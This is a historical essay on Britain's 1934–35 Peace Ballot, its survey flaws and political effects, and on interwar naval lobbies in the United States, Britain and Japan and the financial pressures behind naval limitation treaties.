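The idea for the Peace Ballot came from Ilford, on the edge of London, where a newspaper editor who belonged to the League of Nations Union (LNU) polled residents in January 1934. Large majorities wanted Britain to stay in the League and the Disarmament Conference to continue. But residents voted 18,498 to 5,898 against Britain's Locarno promise to help France or Germany if one attacked the other.

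Lord Cecil, the LNU's president, proposed a national version in March. The LNU would not take on the cost alone, so Cecil set up a separate National Declaration Committee with representatives from 38 societies. Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues (1935) recall in *The Peace Ballot*, the committee's official history, that most people involved would have considered four or five million votes a success. Cecil wanted the ballot to prove to the government and to foreign countries that the British people supported the League.

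More than a thousand local committees divided their constituencies among volunteers, who each called at 30 to 40 houses on average. They left one form per household, which everyone aged eighteen or over could answer and sign, and collected it a few days later. One volunteer in Maryport got a housewife's vote on the twentieth visit by telling her that her neighbours had all signed and were watching from their windows to see if she would. The ballot's headquarters spent £12,000, while a general election cost the party headquarters about £500,000.

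About half a million people volunteered. McCarthy (2010) points out in *Democratizing British Foreign Policy* that the LNU had only 396,000 members, so at least 100,000 volunteers came from other bodies, such as churches and women's organisations. The number was probably much higher, since it is unlikely that every LNU member went door to door.

### The questions and the answers

Cecil's committee announced the result at the Albert Hall on 27 June 1935. These are the latest figures in the official history, with the questions shortened:

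| Question | Yes | No | Yes, as % of yes and no | Yes, as % of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should Britain stay in the League? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 97 | 96 |
| 2. All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 92 | 91 |
| 3. All-round abolition of military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 85 | 82 |
| 4. Ban the private manufacture and sale of arms by international agreement? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 93 | 90 |
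| 5a. Should nations combine to stop an attacker by economic measures? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 94 | 87 |
| 5b. And, if necessary, by military measures? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 74 | 59 |

The military option got 3.2 million fewer yes votes than the economic one. Only 2.4 million people voted against it, and slightly more left the question blank. The committee estimated that 37.9 per cent of people over eighteen had voted, so about 22 per cent of all adults said yes to military measures. That is still a large number of people, but far below the three in four that supporters of the League often quoted.

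### How good was it as a survey?

The ballot was poor by modern standards, and its wording was the worst part. In its *Notes on the Five Questions in the Ballot Paper*, the National Declaration Committee told voters that some arms makers had bribed people, bought up newspapers and spread war scares, but gave no arguments in favour of private arms manufacture. Question 5 asked about two kinds of sanction. The committee explained who should answer "yes" to both and who should answer "yes" and then "no", but gave no guidance to anyone who wanted to vote against both. It also assured voters that a boycott "would in practice almost always be enough" to stop a country from starting a war.

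The Ilford poll is a rough check on how much the wording mattered. Only 24 per cent of those who answered there would keep the Locarno promise to fight for a specific country. When the committee asked nationally whether "the other nations" should combine against an unnamed attacker, 74 per cent said yes. The national question did not mention Britain or what its share of the fighting might be. Ilford was one suburb and the questions differed in several ways, but the organisers themselves credited the new wording. Livingstone and colleagues wrote that dropping Locarno had turned "a large negative majority" into "large affirmative majorities".

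The voters had also selected themselves. Some of the ballot's opponents urged people not to sign, and anyone who took this advice was not counted as a "no". Voters signed their forms, shared them with their families and handed them to a supporter of the campaign, so some will have given the answers they thought their family or the supporter wanted.

Support for military measures was almost the same in London and Wales, although turnout was very different. In London, where turnout was 29 per cent, 69 per cent of those who voted yes or no on these measures said yes. In Wales, which had the country's eight highest constituency turnouts, from 73 to 87 per cent, 70 per cent said yes. If the ballot had attracted only enthusiasts, support should have been lower where turnout was high, so these results are some reassurance about the sample. However, pressure from neighbours was probably strongest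 where nearly everybody voted.

Support for military measures fell during the ballot from over 81 per cent at the end of November to 70 per cent in late January, then recovered to 74. Pugh (1980), in *Pacifism and Politics in Britain, 1931-1935*, attributes the fall to fear of conflict over the Saar, a territory that was about to vote on rejoining Germany. That may be right, but different districts reported each week, so the change could equally reflect which districts were counted.

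The ballot is good evidence that millions of people liked the League and disliked arms makers, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have supported a particular war.

### Beaverbrook, the Conservatives and the coloured leaflets

Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the Daily Express and wanted Britain to keep out of European quarrels, attacked the ballot before the first results came in. On 26 October 1934, according to Mackley, the paper called it a "pledge for war" on its front page and urged readers not to sign. The Express later called it the "Ballot of Blood". These labels were unfair to people who voted only for economic sanctions, but a voter who said yes to 5b was agreeing to fight, a point that Beaverbrook had noticed and the committee played down. Pugh thinks Beaverbrook's campaign did little except give Cecil free publicity.

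The Conservative Party, which dominated the National Government, refused to join the committee and let its local branches decide whether to do so. Leo Amery, a former minister, called the ballot a plot by "astute political gangsters". Austen Chamberlain, the former foreign secretary, sat on the LNU's executive but had missed the meetings that approved the scheme. He and his allies made the committee print their objections. They argued that anyone who answered "yes" to economic measures and "no" to military ones was proposing a bluff and announcing it as one. The committee's notes were on green paper and the objections on blue, and the quarrel over who should receive which became known as the "rainbow" controversy. Chamberlain told the House of Commons that many local committees were giving out no explanations rather than circulate the blue leaflet.

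Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, made the government's main attack on the ballot on 8 November. Hansard's *Private Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* records his complaint that the committee was inviting "the verdict of the uninstructed person" on private arms manufacture without mentioning the difficulties, such as that small countries with no arms factories would have to depend on foreign governments for their weapons. Simon was right that the committee's notes left out these difficulties. Martin Ceadel, who in 1980 described the ballot as the first British referendum, also thought there was "much truth" in Conservative criticism of the questions and leaflets. But the speech made the government look hostile to the League, which was awkward for Simon because the canvassers' own handbook, *The Workers’ Guide to the National Declaration on the League of Nations*, quoted him as calling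 himself "a League of Nations man".

Ministers then tried to distance themselves from the ballot. In December a Conservative MP worried that people would mistake a "National Declaration" for an official document, and the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, replied that the government had "no responsibility whatever" for it (Hansard, 1934). But three members of the government, including the attorney general, Sir Thomas Inskip, supported the ballot in public.

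Labour and the Liberals endorsed the Peace Ballot. At a by-election in Putney in November 1934, the Labour candidate, Edith Summerskill, found it a useful issue, and the government's majority fell from 21,146 to 2,663. The ballot was at most a minor cause of this fall, since the government had been doing badly in by-elections for a year.

### The naval agreement with Germany

Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany on 18 June 1935, nine days before the Albert Hall meeting. Ministers already had a good idea of the result, because the committee published running totals and had counted eleven million votes by 7 June. If the ballot was going to influence naval policy, it should have influenced this agreement.

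The agreement allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, with a higher proportion for submarines. Based on the British ceilings in the Washington and London treaties, 35 per cent came to about 420,000 tons. The Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany about 108,000 tons and no submarines. The agreement therefore limited the German navy, but at nearly four times the tonnage allowed under Versailles.

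The voters had asked for an all-round reduction by international agreement, but the government accepted a large increase and negotiated it with one country, without the consent of France, Italy or the League. Two months earlier, Britain had joined in the League Council's condemnation of German rearmament. The deal is an imperfect test of the ballot's influence, because a supporter who wanted any kind of ceiling might still have welcomed it. But a government taking its instructions from the LNU would hardly have negotiated it this way.

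Bushell (2025), in *Beyond Munich*, argues that the agreement was a deliberate strategy, not a blunder. On this account, British policymakers had been offering Germany concessions since the 1920s, and hoped to uphold the League's system of collective security while protecting British interests. If so, ministers may have seen no conflict between the agreement and the ballot, but the ballot is also unlikely to have influenced the agreement, since the strategy was years older. There is no sign that the votes affected the agreement's terms or timing.

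### Baldwin takes up the League

Stanley Baldwin, who had replaced MacDonald as prime minister in June, met a deputation from the committee on 23 July. According to the official account, reproduced in The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, Cecil assured him that the ballot's only purpose was to show support for a peace policy through the League. Kathleen Courtney told him that most of the volunteers were women, who preferred practical questions to "sentimental appeals for peace in general".

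Baldwin was friendly to the deputation but offered no change in policy. Otago Daily Times' *Faith in League* (1935) reported him saying that he would have put some of the questions differently, and that he was glad the ballot was not a criticism of the government. He told the deputation that the League "remains the sheet anchor of British policy", and that the government would persist in the policy it had followed so far. The Spectator (1935) had predicted in June that no government would now dare to slight the League, and after the deputation it suggested that the ballot had given Baldwin the confidence to call the League a sheet anchor. It probably had, but that only affected how he spoke about policy.

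The next change went further, and came as Italy was preparing to invade Ethiopia, which most people in Britain called Abyssinia. On 11 September the new foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the League Assembly at Geneva that Britain stood for collective resistance to unprovoked aggression. This was very close to what the voters had endorsed in question 5. The day before, however, he and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, had privately ruled out military sanctions and a naval blockade, as Laval later told the French parliament.

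Italy attacked on 3 October. Britain supported the League's economic sanctions, which stopped most imports from Italy but not oil sales to it. The League had imposed no sanctions on Japan over Manchuria, so this was a real change of policy, and the ballot was probably one of the reasons for it. Ministers could see that ten million people had approved of economic measures and far fewer of military ones. But they also had other reasons to stop where they did. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's guide to the ballot for history students, sanctions might mean blockading the aggressor's ports, and Baldwin would not do this until he knew what the Americans would do, a problem that Hoover and MacDonald had left unsolved in 1929.

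### The November election

Baldwin called an election for 14 November, while the League was popular and Italy was unpopular. In a late October speech, reported in the Otago Daily Times article *The Defence Services* (1935), he promised to support the League "with his heart and soul", but said he could not lead a government without the power to remedy the deficiencies in Britain's defences. Voters could therefore support both the League and rearmament by voting for his government.

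The other parties found this hard to answer. About 90 per cent of the candidates on each side mentioned the League in their election addresses, so the issue no longer distinguished Labour from the government. Mackley concludes that Baldwin changed how he presented his policy more than the policy itself, and turned an embarrassment into an advantage. The National Government won more than half the vote.

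Thompson (1981), in *The "Peace Ballot" and the "Rainbow" Controversy*, offers a wider explanation, taken from the historian Maurice Cowling. In the 1930s the parties fought each other over foreign policy, and to win they needed voters in the centre, many of them Liberals who sympathised with the LNU. Baldwin had to describe his policy in terms that these voters would accept. This explanation fits Baldwin's conduct very well. It also means that the ballot had influence because an election was near, and that this influence might not last afterwards.

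The ballot may also have affected the date of the election. Baldwin could have waited until the following year, but the League's popularity in the autumn was a good reason to hold the election early. He would have had this reason even without the ballot, though, because Hoare's speech and the invasion had made the League front-page news.

### The outcry over Hoare and Laval

Less than a month after the election, Hoare and Laval agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy much of what it wanted. Ethiopia would have handed over territory and let Italy control the economy of a large area in the south, in exchange for an outlet to the sea. French newspapers published the terms on 9 December. MPs received a great many angry letters, and many Conservatives shared their voters' anger. The Cabinet had at first accepted the plan but now abandoned it, and Hoare resigned on 18 December.

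This is the clearest case in these years of public opinion overturning a British decision on foreign policy. The immediate cause was that ministers had just won an election on their support for the League, and people could see that they were breaking their promise. But the ballot had helped persuade them to make that promise. It had also left hundreds of thousands of people who had gone from door to door explaining collective security, and Cecil had urged the local committees to continue and to call on their MPs.

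The protesters stopped one policy but did not get the one they wanted. Britain and the League never cut off Italy's oil. Italy completed its conquest of Ethiopia in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that July.

### Did the ballot delay rearmament?

The older charge against the ballot is that it frightened Baldwin out of rearming in time to face Hitler. He seemed to confirm this in November 1936, when he asked the House of Commons whether anyone thought "this pacific democracy" would have rallied to a call for rearmament. He said that nothing would have made the loss of an election more certain. Winston Churchill and others treated this as a confession that Baldwin had put his party before his country.

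Williamson (2004), in *Baldwin's Reputation*, explains how the charge became established and why historians dropped it. Churchill had quoted the passage selectively. Baldwin said in the same speech that he was talking about 1933 and 1934, and that he had won a large majority for rearmament in 1935. The ballot also deserves little of the blame because the committee announced its first results in November 1934, too late to influence what Baldwin thought in 1933, when the loss of a by-election at East Fulham had alarmed his party.

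The ballot did not stop rearmament. The government had announced a larger air force in July 1934. It published the case for general rearmament in March 1935, when votes were coming in at two million a month, and announced much bigger programmes in 1936 and 1937.

Baldwin did adjust how he presented rearmament. Two weeks before the election he promised the Peace Society that there would be "no great armaments", which was reassuring and rather misleading. He may also have rearmed a little more slowly than he would have if the public had been less anxious. Williamson accepts that the speed and scale of rearmament are still debatable, but money, factory capacity and diplomacy also limited them.

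The ballot was a weak argument against rearming. Its organisers had asked about reductions that all countries would make together, so a voter could say yes to question 2 and still want more British ships and aircraft until the others agreed. A voter who said yes to question 5b was arguably asking for more, because Britain could not help to stop an aggressor by force without a strong navy. Churchill saw this, and in his memoirs he called the policy in question 5 "positive and courageous" and thought the country would have supported it. If he was right, Baldwin had less to fear from peace opinion than Churchill assumed in his other accusation.

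### What did Cecil gain?

Pugh sees the ballot mainly as a manoeuvre to rescue the LNU. The League's failure over Manchuria had disillusioned its supporters, and the LNU's subscribers fell from 410,000 in 1931 to 377,824 in 1933. Some supporters were turning to pacifism. Cecil needed to turn a vague wish for peace into support for collective security, and he appeared to succeed, since only 17,482 people gave the "Christian Pacifist" answer to question 5b. The LNU had gained about 20,000 subscribers by the end of 1934, when the committee had counted fewer than half a million votes, so the canvassing must have attracted them rather than the result.

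McCarthy is more interested in the people who took part, and treats the ballot as an attempt to make foreign policy democratic by giving ordinary men and women a say in questions that diplomats had kept to themselves. Her approach is compatible with Pugh's, because Cecil could have wanted both to save his organisation and to educate the public. But the ballot was much better at getting people to take part than at giving them control, since ministers still decided which sanctions to use after people had said they wanted them.

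Cecil wrote in 1941 that he had no doubt the ballot influenced ministers "for the time, but not permanently". Pacifism kept growing, and by 1939 the new Peace Pledge Union claimed over 100,000 members. In 1938 a colleague suggested a second ballot to stop the LNU from losing more subscribers, but Cecil refused.

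## Who campaigned for bigger navies, and how well did they do?

Navy leagues in the United States, Britain and Japan campaigned for more warships, with help from naval officers, patriotic societies and, in America, shipbuilders. All three governments still ratified the London treaty of 1930. The American league collapsed soon afterwards, and the British one never had much control over policy. In Japan, however, the navy's supporters later brought the treaties to an end.

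### Gardiner and the American Navy League

Retired officers and civilians ran the Navy League of the United States. It organised an annual Navy Day, with speeches and tours of ships, and published figures showing that America had fallen behind the other Washington powers in new construction. Its president, William Howard Gardiner, had never served in the navy. During the fight over the cruiser bill of 1929, he constantly supplied congressional committees and reporters with statistics from naval officers. He argued that America, like Britain, imported more food than it exported and needed a fleet to protect its trade. Fanning notes that the league criticised Britain but not Japan, partly because the West Coast, where anti-Japanese feeling was strongest, already supported the navy.

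Officers had a good reason to work through civilians, because the law forbade officials to ask for more money once the president had announced his budget. A supporter of a stronger navy, writing in the Virginia Quarterly Review around 1929, thought this rule had backfired. Coolidge's budget director had cut the training of reserve officers as well as the regular forces. Serving officers had to keep quiet, but the typical active reservist "knows who his Congressman is, and lets his Congressman know it". The writer was defending the agitation and had an interest in blaming Coolidge for it, but the argument is plausible, and Gardiner's statistics show that officers found other people to speak for them.

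The league also had allies. Stanwood Menken, a New York corporate lawyer who had founded the National Security League in 1915, in 1922 planned rallies against congressmen who opposed building up to the treaty limits. The American Legion, the main veterans' organisation, attacked pacifists but put more work into veterans' benefits. The Hearst papers and the Chicago Tribune supported a big navy, though most of the press opposed it.

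The lobby achieved rather little before 1927. Congress authorised eight cruisers in 1924, but the lobby failed to get a bill for twenty-two passed that year, and a House committee shelved a bill for ten in 1926. The lobby did much better in 1929, when Congress authorised fifteen, though Fanning credits this more to the failure at Geneva and the age of the fleet than to the lobby.

### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

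The best-known American navalist was William Shearer, a lobbyist who went to the Geneva conference of 1927 as a journalist. Executives of the Bethlehem and New York shipbuilding companies had hired him that March, in an arrangement that also included the Newport News company. The builders had calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them up to $54 million.

Shearer had already published a novel about an American officer who discovers a Japanese plot to crush the United States. At Geneva he handed reporters tables of guns and tonnage taken from a booklet by the navy's General Board. He also claimed that Britain was over its limit for capital ships, and when the New York Times repeated this, the British complained to the State Department. Secretary of State Kellogg asked Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, whether steel interests had lobbyists in Geneva. Gibson said he knew of none,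 although the British had by then shown him their police file on Shearer.

Shearer was less well informed than he seemed. Rear Admiral Schofield, one of the American advisers, dined with him and wrote in his diary that Shearer had done all the talking. French journalists, not Shearer, revealed the biggest secret of the conference, the size of the British cruiser demand.

Some people who had been at Geneva thought Shearer did real damage. The reporter Drew Pearson later testified that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill (Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal*, 1929). William Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation, accused Shearer of deliberately misrepresenting a statement that Britain did not dispute America's claim to parity (Papers Past's *Against Britain*). But Bridgeman also had to explain his own part in the conference's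 failure. There is no sign that the British Cabinet or Coolidge, whose refusals ended the conference, relied on Shearer for anything, and Fanning concludes that he made little difference to the negotiations.

### How the scandal helped the disarmers

Shearer revealed his own role in 1929, when he sued the three companies for $257,655 in back pay. He said he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference, and that the companies had paid him only $25,000 of what they owed (Time's *National Affairs*).

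President Hoover saw how useful this was. On 7 September he publicly invited the companies' directors to explain themselves. The same day, a congressman on the House naval committee telegraphed him to ask for a full investigation. Bethlehem replied, in a letter reproduced by The American Presidency Project, that its president and its chairman, Charles Schwab, could not recall hearing of Shearer before December 1927. On 10 September the Senate's naval committee voted for an inquiry (Papers Past's *Full Inquiry*). Time reported that the Senate provided $10,000 for it.

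Hoover was by then arguing with the General Board over heavy cruisers, and he met its admirals at the White House the next day. He told Secretary of State Stimson that Shearer could serve as a "useful public example", which they would need later. Nothing suggests that the admirals gave way because of Shearer, but the scandal made them harder to defend in public.

The hearings lasted from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930 (catalogue entry for the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference*, 1930), ending ten days before the London Conference opened. Clinton Bardo, president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. This was much more than Shearer had admitted, perhaps because it included his lobbying in Washington. Bardo also said that shipbuilders had spent $143,000 to promote a law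 on merchant shipping in 1928 (Papers Past's *Big Navies*), about three times what they had paid Shearer. Schwab called hiring Shearer "most unwise" (Papers Past's *Big Navy Propaganda*).

Shearer's claims about his influence varied with his audience. After the conference, he took credit for its failure, according to Time's *Army & Navy*. In March 1929 he wrote to the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of the cruiser bill (Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders*). Before the Senate committee, he denied that he had broken up the conference (Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*). Neither version is very reliable, because he had reason to exaggerate his influence when he wanted money from shipbuilders and to play it down when senators were questioning him.

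The State Department investigated and found that Shearer had hardly influenced the American delegates, but the scandal hurt the lobby. Fanning thinks it did much to turn newspapers and Congress against shipbuilders and supporters of a big navy. Shearer had belonged to the speakers' bureau of the National Security League, which lost members after investigators questioned its officials. He hired Carnegie Hall for a lecture on Geneva but drew only 350 people, half of them with free tickets. During the London Conference, the acting secretary of state told British observers that the navy's supporters were much less "potent" than they had been a year or two earlier.

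The peace groups benefited from the scandal, though they had done little to cause it. The scandal may also have helped the London treaty through the Senate, which approved it on 21 July 1930 by 58 votes to 9. The treaty needed only 45 votes, so it would probably have passed anyway.

Gardiner ruined his own organisation the next year with a pamphlet called *The President and the Navy*. It was so abusive about Hoover that the president appointed a committee to investigate the Navy League and forbade naval officers to belong to the league. Federal agents found that the league, supposedly a national body, had no branches outside Washington. Hoover shrewdly appointed league members from his own administration to the committee, and they condemned the league anyway. Its membership fell sharply and Gardiner had to resign.

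Suspicion of arms makers continued, and in April 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry. Dorothy Detzer of the WILPF had lobbied hard for it. Over the next two years the committee questioned bankers, arms makers and shipbuilders, and gathered embarrassing evidence of bribes abroad and of shipbuilders dividing up navy contracts. It did not prove the popular theory that such people had taken America into the world war, but it strengthened support for the neutrality laws that Congress began passing in 1935.

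The Nye Committee did very little for naval limitation. Disarmers had largely discredited the men who sold warships, but Congress was still buying more ships. About two weeks before the Senate created the committee, President Roosevelt signed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised 102 ships to bring the navy up to treaty strength.

### Britain's Navy League

The British Navy League began the period by supporting disarmament. In 1921 its chairman and its general secretary, a rear admiral, persuaded it to back the Washington Conference. The league declared that the only alternative to competitive building was an international agreement. Five members of its executive committee resigned, including the Conservative MP Patrick Hannon, who called the league a "bedraggled and demoralised kitchen-maid of the League of Nations Union", as *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* recounts. The league's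 support for the conference is striking evidence of how far belief in naval agreements had spread, because no peace group had forced the league to adopt it. But a navalist could also support a treaty simply because Britain could not afford a naval race with America.

The league soon changed back. In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government suspended work on a naval base at Singapore, and the league organised a protest meeting at which Winston Churchill spoke. Stanley Baldwin, then leader of the opposition, was "delighted" that the league had taken up the question. His Conservatives won the election that autumn and resumed the work, which they would probably have done even without the league.

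The Admiralty found the league useful but was careful about associating with it publicly. Late in 1930 the league's general secretary told his committee that the Admiralty wanted the league to stress that Britain should build all the tonnage the new treaty allowed. Civil servants, who could not publicly contradict their ministers, could get the league to do it.

Before Churchill addressed a Navy League meeting in February 1930, during the London Conference, he received an informal message from the Foreign Office saying that a speech threatening the government if it gave way any more would be "extremely welcome". Churchill wrote to a former prime minister that he would give the government "the support of a good hearty kick". Somebody at the Foreign Office evidently thought that angry navalists would help British negotiators, who could then say that Parliament would not accept further concessions.

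In public, the Navy League's main opponent was the League of Nations Union (LNU). In February 1928 the Navy League and its counterpart for aircraft, the Air League, published a joint letter in The Times objecting to "extremists" in the LNU who supposedly wanted Britain to disarm alone. They had first asked Lord Cecil to sign it, but he refused because the two service leagues were national in outlook and the LNU was international. The LNU said repeatedly that it opposed one-sided disarmament, but the Navy League kept making the accusation into the 1930s. The accusation was false but effective, because one-sided disarmament was much easier to argue against than a treaty.

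The Navy League could also lose an audience through these attacks. In 1934 the National Federation of Women's Institutes, which ran clubs for women mostly in the countryside, stopped inviting Navy League lecturers because some had used its meetings to attack pacifism and the League of Nations.

*Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* concludes that neither service league could claim to have directly influenced a government decision on disarmament. The outcome of the London treaty supports this conclusion. The Navy League sent leaflets to MPs and held meetings around the country, with Churchill as its main speaker, but MacDonald still signed the treaty and accepted fifty cruisers. When Baldwin moved to refer the treaty to a committee, the House of Commons rejected his motion.

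### Japan: the navy as its own lobby

In Japan the lobby is difficult to separate from the navy. During the London Conference the Japanese Navy League, a federation of pro-navy organisations, ran a campaign to "educate" the public, with the city of Tokyo among its sponsors. Naval officers spoke in schools and public halls about why Japan needed 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers. The new American ambassador was surprised to find that the press, the public and officials were all following the talks and opposed anything less than 70 per cent.

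Fanning describes Japanese navy groups as smaller and less influential than Western ones, because officers had enough power in government not to need them. He later calls the Japanese league the most important of the three. Both descriptions can be right if the league was weak as an independent organisation but an effective way for the navy to reach the public.

The peace societies worked under very different conditions. The largest, the League of Nations Association, received 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry in 1924–25 and had to avoid offending it. Newspapers that reported on politics had to leave a deposit with the government, which could keep the money if it objected to what they printed. Editors sometimes replaced risky words with the letters x and o. In 1930, only a weak association for arms reduction openly opposed the Navy League.

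Even so, the government won the argument over the treaty. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had a large majority in the lower house, and most newspapers accepted the terms. The opposition came from inside the state. Admiral Katō Kanji, chief of the naval staff, said the Americans and British were offering Japan crumbs and telling it to eat them. When the navy minister, Admiral Takarabe, came home from London, a junior officer handed him a dagger and called him a traitor.

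The dispute was over who had the right to decide the size of the navy. The naval staff said the emperor did, on the navy's advice, and that the Cabinet had overstepped its authority by instructing the delegates in London. Ministers replied that a treaty was a matter of politics and economics. The main opposition party attacked the treaty but would not fully endorse the navy's argument, since the admirals might one day use it against a government formed by that party. Army officers were also annoyed that Hamaguchi, a civilian, had run the navy ministry while Takarabe was away.

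Hamaguchi avoided claiming outright that the Cabinet could approve the treaty alone. On 24 July he submitted it to the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties. The council's investigating committee spent weeks on the question without reaching a conclusion. He therefore argued his case before the emperor and the full council, which voted unanimously for ratification.

His victory did not last. Katō and Takarabe both resigned during the crisis, along with other senior officers. On 14 November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound the following August. (Fanning puts the assassination in early 1931.) The naval staff then used manoeuvring and threats to remove admirals who had supported the treaty. In May 1932 young naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. At their trial they denounced the London treaty, and the authorities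 let their denunciations be publicised as widely as possible. Wakatsuki Reijirō, who had led the delegation to London, defended the treaty in a speech in October 1933 but soon stopped, knowing that he was probably marked for assassination. A year later, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

### Does the political system explain the difference?

Fanning thinks the main reason peace groups did better in some countries than in others was "domestic structure", an idea he takes from political scientists. A system is open if outsiders can reach decision-makers through an independent legislature, competing parties and elections. It is strong if the executive can easily carry out its own policy and reject other people's. He classifies the three countries like this:

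| Country | Access for outside groups | Executive | What peace groups achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open: independent Congress, weak parties, active press | Weak | The most influence, but only partial victories |
| Britain | Open: independent Parliament, active press | Fairly strong: powerful parties and civil service | A hearing, but governments often diluted their proposals |
| Japan | Closed: weak parliament, censored press | Strong: bureaucracy and armed forces | Very little |

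British campaigners had less influence on naval policy than American ones, even though Britons signed the disarmament petition of 1932 at nearly six times the American rate. Fanning gives part of the reason. An American group could work on individual congressmen, who often voted against their party leaders, while a British group had to persuade the leaders themselves. Another reason is that British campaigners cared more about the League of Nations than about cruisers.

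In Japan it is harder to compare the peace movement with the political system, because the system kept the movement weak. Censorship and subsidies limited what the peace societies could say, so they might have been larger in a freer country.

The scheme works less well for executives. Hoover's executive was supposedly weak, yet he overruled his admirals and wrecked the Navy League. MacDonald's was stronger on paper, but he led a minority government and had to be careful with the Admiralty. The Japanese state could easily ignore peace groups, but its prime minister needed months to get a treaty past his own navy, and then a gunman shot him. The state was "strong" in its dealings with outsiders, but the Cabinet had little control over the armed forces. That lack of control did more to end naval limitation than the weakness of the peace societies did.

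Fanning also treats the international situation as roughly the same for all three countries until the early 1930s, so that he can compare their politics. But Japan repeatedly sent troops to China in 1927 and 1928, and he himself reports that its peace groups had shifted their attention from disarmament to China and Manchuria by 1929. American and British groups had no comparable crisis so close to home.

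Threats explain when governments signed better than political systems do. All three signed in 1922 and again in 1930, under very different systems. Japan's system was already closed both times, so it can't by itself explain why Japan wanted to leave by 1934. The conquest of Manchuria, the Depression and the purge of the treaty's supporters explain that better. Domestic structure therefore explains who got a hearing far better than it explains what governments agreed to.

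### Why uneven pressure matters

Campaigners can help most where a government already listens, but a treaty between several countries depends on the least willing one. If three governments must all sign, and their independent chances of doing so are 90, 80 and 30 per cent, the chance of a treaty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22 per cent. Making the first government certain to sign raises this only to 24 per cent, while adding the same ten points to the third government's chances raises it to 29 per cent. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real governments watch each other, and in 1930 three of them went ahead without France and Italy. But American and British peace groups did most of their work on the two governments that needed the least persuading, and they had no practical way to reach the Japanese public.

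Uneven pressure also affects the terms. Stimson and MacDonald went to London thinking Japan might accept the old 60 per cent ratio. Fanning says they failed to see that the Japanese press and public now saw a higher one as a patriotic necessity. The navy's campaign had left Hamaguchi less room to give way, and he got close to 70 per cent overall. Hoover accepted this because he considered Hamaguchi's government a force for peace and wanted it to survive. A government with navalists at home could thus ask for more than one whose voters badly wanted a treaty and might blame it if the talks failed.

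The public in an open country can also help to enforce a treaty. Congress and the American press argued over their navy's ships one by one. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers displaced 11,200 tons at launch, over the 10,000-ton limit. The London treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Americans and British only suspected what was happening. A Japanese editor who printed the figures would have broken the law.

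## Was it pacifism or the need to save money that limited navies?

The need to save money did more than pacifism to keep navies small, though it doesn't fully explain the treaties. For most of the 1920s, taxpayers and peace campaigners both wanted smaller navies, so it is hard to tell which group influenced governments. When the two groups disagreed, the campaigners usually lost. In 1933 and 1934, when building warships was expected to create jobs, the American government ordered them despite strong anti-war feeling.

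### What navies cost

Fanning reports that naval appropriations took 32 per cent of Japan's national budget, 12 per cent of America's and 9 per cent of Britain's in the fiscal year that ended in June 1922. Japan's naval spending had nearly tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. Interest on the war debt cost the United States about twice as much as the navy, so Fanning is wrong to call the navy the largest single American expense.

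The share of the budget that went to the navy does not by itself explain who wanted limits. Japan's navy took the largest share, and Japan did have a strong financial reason to sign. Its prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told the Diet that because of the Washington Conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future". But the Americans, who could best afford a naval race, made the proposal, and the British government was under heavy pressure to save although its navy took the smallest share. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, point out that the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, a fall not matched until 2020.

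Some argue that American power mattered more than either pacifism or the need to save money. If Japan tried to compete with the United States, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō said, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it." He was talking about America's money as well as Japan's. A country that wants to match its rivals has to spend more when they do, so it can save more through a treaty that limits every fleet than by cutting its own and hoping the others follow.

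As chancellor of the exchequer, Winston Churchill said he could find no savings unless Britain either reached a naval agreement or gave up its aim of equalling the strongest foreign navy. Yet in 1927, much as he wanted to save money, he thought the proposed treaty too dangerous. He helped to persuade the Cabinet to insist on the six-inch gun, which ended the Geneva naval conference.

### The Ten Year Rule and the Geddes cuts

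Britain began cutting its navy before the Washington Conference, with little public campaigning for naval disarmament. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to plan as if Britain and its empire would fight no major war for a decade (text in International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*). A minister confirmed in March 1922 that the Army had received this instruction for its estimates (UK Parliament's *Estimates 1919*). In 1920 the Admiralty suspended new production and reduced the battle fleet to twenty fully commissioned capital ships.

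Lloyd George then appointed a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes, a former navy minister, to look for savings across the government. Early in 1922 the committee recommended cutting about £21 million from naval estimates of about £81 million. The Admiralty resisted. The catalogue entry *Official* (1922) for Churchill's Cabinet papers lists the Admiralty's memorandum on the Geddes report and its proposals for savings, and correspondence from the navy minister about building two new battleships. The Washington treaty allowed Britain these two ships, so the Cabinet was cutting the navy and adding to it in the same year. British naval spending fell to about £56 million in 1922–23 and stayed between £50 million and £60 million until 1935.

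In 1928 Churchill arranged for the Ten Year Rule to be renewed every year, which restarted the ten years of expected peace each time. The Cabinet abandoned it in March 1932, six months after Japan invaded Manchuria.

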